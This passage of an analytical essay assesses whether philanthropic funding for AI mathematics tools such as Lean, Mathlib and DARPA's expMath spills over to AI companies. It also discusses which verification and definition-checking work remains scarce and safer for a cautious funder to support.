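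OpenAI also solved one of the problems that DARPA had named when it told testers which areas of mathematics to cover. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI found solutions that do. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven experienced formalizers, explains that the Lean version mattered a great deal because the written proof is mostly incomprehensible, yet there seems to be little doubt that the result is correct.

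In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that most of the results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error.

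Given this record, p is very likely low for a general prover. OpenAI's model can do many other things, so the company would have had reasons to build it even if no mathematician had wanted it. A rival prover funded by an £18 million grant would have had to compete with a new general-purpose model every few months.

Yet DARPA's website still describes a "wide gap" between the best AI and research in pure mathematics, which was reasonable in early 2025 but is now out of date. DARPA could still be right that companies neglect part of the problem. It wanted AI to find lemmas that mathematicians could understand and reuse, and Avigad and colleagues complain that most of OpenAI's October papers are impenetrable. One of the four challenges Shafto listed in February was to turn formal proofs back into something people can use. In the formula, expMath's value may now lie more in D than in how fast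 it proves theorems.

### Which donor-funded tools the companies used

AI companies have used Lean and Mathlib. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof relied on both to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Harmonic, Axiom, OpenAI and Anthropic have since produced proofs in Lean. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists among its supporters Alex Gerko, the Sloan Foundation, the Richard Merkin Foundation and Simons Foundation International.

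OpenAI and Anthropic have also adopted the Lean community's methods for catching bad proofs. Comparator, a program launched in June 2026, runs a submitted proof in isolation and then rechecks it independently. Two months later, Anthropic announced results about the Riemann zeta function with formal proofs that passed Comparator's checks. OpenAI included a set of Comparator challenges when it released ten earlier results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the main files for those results had no missing proofs, used only the three standard axioms and did not use the option that requires users to trust Lean's compiler.

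This is direct evidence that companies benefit from tools donors support, but the size of the spillover depends on how companies use those tools. If a company develops a model without Lean and then uses Lean to check its finished proofs, the results become more trustworthy but the model doesn't become more capable. Lean does help make the model more capable if the company trains it on Mathlib, or on the results of checking millions of attempted proofs in Lean.

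Some of the donated money is explicitly meant to support AI training. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* listed tools for extracting AI training data from Mathlib among its goals for September 2026. Renaissance Philanthropy wants the AI for Math Fund to increase the size, diversity and quality of AI training datasets. All these materials are open, so benefits to companies are part of the plan.

These donors could have caused at most part of the companies' success, because some of it came before their money. AlphaProof's silver medal came five months before the AI for Math Fund opened and a year before Gerko's $10 million gift. His gift became public in the same month as the gold-medal results, so it could not have paid for the work behind them. Mathlib is older still, and volunteers had built much of it before AI companies took an interest.

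Adam Marblestone leads Convergent Research, which houses Lean FRO. He said in Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement of Gerko's gift that it allowed the organisation "to move faster". The gift probably helped the AI companies move faster too, but nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe what they would have done without it.

Companies have started to pay for Lean as well. Harmonic announced a donation to Lean FRO in February 2026, and in July Amazon announced the largest single donation in the organisation's history, which must have exceeded the $5 million that Gerko gave. If philanthropic donors withdrew now, companies might keep Lean going, which would lower p for further grants, but they would have less reason to pay for the parts that matter mainly to mathematicians.

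There is much less evidence about the AI for Math Fund's own projects. Lean FRO's long timeline of developments includes the Mathlib Initiative but none of the projects from the fund's first round, many of which are probably unfinished. So far, companies have used shared infrastructure, but none is known to have gained a better prover from one of the fund's research grants.

Missing infrastructure can still limit a company's prover. Math Inc.'s system, Gauss, turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean. But Poiroux, who works on the system, told Scientific American that the company could not yet formalize proofs in many areas of mathematics because Lean still lacked the necessary building blocks. When donor-funded reviewers help add a new area to Mathlib, they also help Math Inc. and its competitors formalize more mathematics.

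AI can now write some of the missing building blocks. In July 2026, Lean users launched Tau Ceti, a library that AI writes on top of Mathlib, following plans that people control. Axiom used it for a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. This lowers p even for library-building, if people can trust and use what the AI writes.

### What remains scarce

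People who can check definitions are still in short supply. The classification's statement in Tau Ceti imports more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give it its meaning, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and regards Axiom's success in proving the statement as by far the best evidence that it is correct. A proof is reasonable evidence for such an intricate theorem, since a random mistake in the statement would probably make it false, but it would be poor evidence for a safety specification, where a mistake can easily weaken the requirement and make it easier to prove.

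Lean code can also prove a theorem other than the paper's main one. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. Xena's author expects most of the results to pass further checks, but says nobody has yet done those checks systematically for many of them.

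Shafto's first listed challenge is this problem of checking whether the formal version means the same thing as the original. In his slides, he suggests deriving consequences from a formal definition and comparing them with what mathematicians have written about the same idea. The faulty definition of "odd", n = k + 1, implies that 4 is odd. Any school textbook contradicts this, so a program could flag the definition without having to interpret its author's intent. The method works less well for a new specification of how a power grid should behave, because there may be no textbook to compare it with.

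Review takes time even when the code is good. When the Mathlib Initiative wrote its plan, about 300 proposed additions to Mathlib were waiting for review. The Initiative called the review queue "the primary constraint on Mathlib's growth" and aimed to respond within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026. Faster provers make the queue longer because they produce more code without adding reviewers.

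Much of what AI produces is also hard to reuse. After Math Inc. formalized a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions, the mathematicians already working on it tried to tidy up the code. They found it easier to start again, still with plenty of help from AI, according to Avigad and six colleagues. Avigad's group also expects little lasting value from Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile that code and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

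Avigad and colleagues conclude that mathematics needs a comprehensive, high-quality library, and that a bad formalization of a known result is worse than none. Several of them have spent years building such libraries, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But their examples support it, and so does Gerko's existing funding for professional reviewers. Ammann likewise expects trust in software to depend increasingly on the specifications.

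### Which grants should now worry a cautious funder

A small grant for a general prover is less likely to noticeably speed up AI than it was in 2024. But such a grant would also do less good now, so the case for declining it is stronger. A safety funder can now conclude that its money would do more elsewhere without first deciding whether provers are dangerous.

Spillover is a more serious concern for things that companies cannot easily get. At Maryland, Mohammad Hajiaghayi's expMath team wants to capture how expert mathematicians reason, including their failed attempts and how they break problems down, and turn it into "trainable structure for AI systems". Published papers leave most of this out, so a company would have to persuade mathematicians to record it. That makes p higher than for another prover, and the reasoning habits in the data could be useful far beyond mathematics. ARIA's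 toolkit and the verification benchmarks raise a similar question but have a more direct safety benefit.

Checking definitions is safer to fund. A reviewer who finds that a firewall's specification leaves out expired passwords makes the firewall safer, no matter who built the prover. The corrected specification might also become training data, but one repaired definition adds little to what a general-purpose model can do. However, this work is slow and depends on a few experts, so a funder can't expand it nearly as fast as companies can expand their provers.
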